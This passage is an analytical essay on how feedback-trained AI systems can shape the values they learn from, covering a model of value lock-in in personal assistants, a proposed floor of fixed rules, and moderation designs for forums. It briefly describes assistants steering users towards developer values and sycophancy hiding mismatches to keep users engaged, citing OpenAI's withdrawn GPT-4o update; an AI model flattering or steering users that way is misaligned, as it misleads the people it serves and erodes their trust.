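Feedback is less useful as a guide if the system has shaped the opinions behind it. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, explored this in July 2026 with a mathematical model of people who use personal AI assistants. In the model, V is a user's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the values that would best suit the user's social circumstances. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, one step takes them to

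M′ = (1 − λ)M + λV

V′ = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, α is how strongly it pulls the user back towards that picture, and w is how fast the user learns from circumstances.

If values drift steadily by d per step, the picture ends up behind the user by d / λ. A drift of 0.01 therefore produces a lag of 0.1 when λ = 0.1 and 1.0 when λ = 0.01. The strength α doesn't affect this lag, but it does affect how far the user falls behind circumstances, which is

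(1 + α / λ) × d / w

With the model's default value of w = 0.05, this gives:

| Assistant | Picture's lag behind the user | User's lag behind circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.2 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

An assistant that learns slowly and influences its user strongly therefore does the most to slow the user's adaptation to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. In one simulation, they made a large, sudden change in circumstances. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 were still far behind at the end. They also kept using their assistants, because an assistant that matches its user's outdated values still seems trustworthy.

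"Lock-in" suggests something more permanent than the model implies. In this model, a user stays behind permanently only if circumstances keep changing, and the paper proves that the effect of a single sudden change always fades. At the default rates, the equations imply that a user closes half of the gap in about 14 steps without an assistant, 25 steps with α = 0.1 and 80 steps with α = 0.5.

Another version of the model is closer to how norms work, because it lets circumstances move towards the users' average values. If they do so at a rate of 0.05, then without assistants, outside pressure for change has half its full effect on the pace of change. With assistants and α = 0.1, it has a third of its full effect when λ = 0.1 and a twelfth when λ = 0.01. On a forum, the equivalent would be members learning what is acceptable from the posts that stay up, then flagging posts by that standard,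 so that the classifier helps to preserve the norm it was meant to follow.

A system can also steer its users. When the researchers add a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, every assistant pulls its user towards those values. Suppose two separate groups would naturally settle at +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the assistant weights the developer's values and the user's equally, and the other settings are at their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5.

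All these results follow from assumptions that the paper doesn't test on people. It cites experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, including one where conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. But that chatbot moved people away from what they had believed, so the experiment doesn't show the effect the model assumes, in which an assistant pulls its users back towards their earlier values.

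The model also has assistants pull at full strength on people who have nearly stopped using them. At the default settings, the probability of use is 95% with a lag of 0.1 but only 0.7% with a lag of 1.0. The most extreme results in the table would therefore apply to people who hardly used the assistant. Sycophancy could keep them using it by hiding the mismatch. If it hid nine-tenths of the effect, the probability would rise from 0.7% to 61%.

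Finally, the model treats every change in circumstances as one that users ought to follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. Their proposed remedy is to make the assistant learn faster and pull on the user less whenever the user falls behind circumstances. This has the same weakness, because somebody first has to decide which way the user ought to move.

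### Rules that feedback cannot change

Kazeev and Phan propose a floor, a set of rules that user feedback can't change. Their AI system would aim to solve the user's problem competently, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, it could adapt its language and manners to its users. It could also adapt its advice on questions where reasonable values differ, such as how much to rely on family in old age.

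The argument for these four standards is that developers don't have to rely on users' approval to test whether a system meets them. They can check claims against facts and advice against results. Honesty means that the system doesn't assert what it estimates to be false, and lawfulness concerns whether rules apply predictably to everyone. As minimum requirements, these standards protect well against flattery, because praise for a hopeless business plan fails them however much the user enjoys it.

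The floor works less well against cruelty. The joke about the wheelchair user may contain no false claim and break no law, and hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, by Kazeev and Phan's figures. They could reply that competent advice takes account of the harm to the child. But they also treat disagreement about which outcomes matter as a legitimate difference in values, which belongs above the floor. A rule against cruelty therefore also requires deciding whose suffering counts.

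Kazeev and Phan's proposal is vague about who decides how far the system should follow its users. They want alignment teams to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They say this needs no new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. But the right to challenge a rule doesn't give these groups a vote on it, so the developer could both write the rules and judge the objections.

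Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that the floor reflects one culture, and reply that its standards refer to external benchmarks, not to any population's preferences. A benchmark can show whether a statement is accurate, but not that accuracy should outrank kindness or that the list should have four items. Kazeev and Phan concede that relying on external benchmarks is itself a choice from within a tradition. They defend it on the grounds that the alignment community already accepts it in practice, which is an appeal to majority opinion within a small profession.

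No procedure fully avoids this difficulty, since somebody has to choose the first people to write the minimum rules, just as somebody has to choose the first voters. But a forum doesn't have to leave those rules to its owners or its majority. Representatives of the members, of the groups most often mocked and of outsiders whom members have harassed could write the rules together, and an independent panel could hear challenges once a year. A surge of flags could prompt an early review of a rule without changing it automatically.

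The floor should also be a short list of prohibitions. A ban on threats leaves communities free to differ about everything else, while a system that constantly steered them all towards one ideal could make them more alike, as in the example of the two groups. The rules should describe acts instead of words wherever possible. For example, they should forbid attacking people for their sexuality instead of forbidding a particular slur, because a ban on the word would fix its old meaning.

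### Choosing a design

The four designs handle the same cases differently:

| Design | Newly reclaimed word | Cruel joke that most members like | One-week flagging campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adaptation | Accepted once feedback changes | Stays up | Can change any rule |
| Fixed floor, adaptation above it | Accepted if the floor bans attacks instead of words | Removed if the floor covers it | Can change only rules above the floor |
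| Slow adaptation with review | Accepted late | Stays up unless reviewers object | Reviewers can reject it |
| Separate settings per user | Each reader decides | Hidden from readers who object | Changes only the campaigners' settings |

Full adaptation is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the people affected are the ones giving feedback. A gardening forum can let its members decide, through their flags, whether recipes are off topic. Full adaptation is a poor choice for rules about abuse, because a cruel majority or a determined campaign could change them.

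Making the system adapt more slowly gives some protection against campaigns, but it also makes the system lag further behind real changes in the norm, as the first equation in the lock-in model shows. Suppose the forum updates its system once a week. If λ = 0.1, a campaign that controlled all the feedback for one week would move the system 10% of the way to the campaign's view, and the system would run about ten weeks behind a steady change in the real norm. If λ = 0.01, the campaign would move it only 1% of the way, but the system would run about 100 weeks behind.

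Human review can improve on this trade-off because reviewers can tell some campaigns from real changes in norms and accept the real changes sooner. But reviewers need the power to stop an update. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Reviewers also need to come from more than one group, or they will judge which changes are real by a single group's norms.

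Separate settings work well for matters of taste. In its shorter account, OpenAI says that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users, and describes plans to let people choose among several personalities. A forum could let each reader decide how much swearing to see. Letting people choose such settings openly is safer than inferring them from behaviour, because readers can notice and correct a setting they no longer want.

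Settings can't protect anyone from the effects of what other people read. A disabled member can hide the joke, but newcomers will still see it and may conclude that the forum approves. The journalist gains nothing if a few sympathetic members hide the posts that organise her harassment.

A forum can therefore use different designs for different rules. It could leave swearing to each reader's settings and use members' flags to determine whether memes are off topic. It could require a review before feedback changes the line between teasing and abuse, and keep its bans on threats and organised harassment regardless of feedback.
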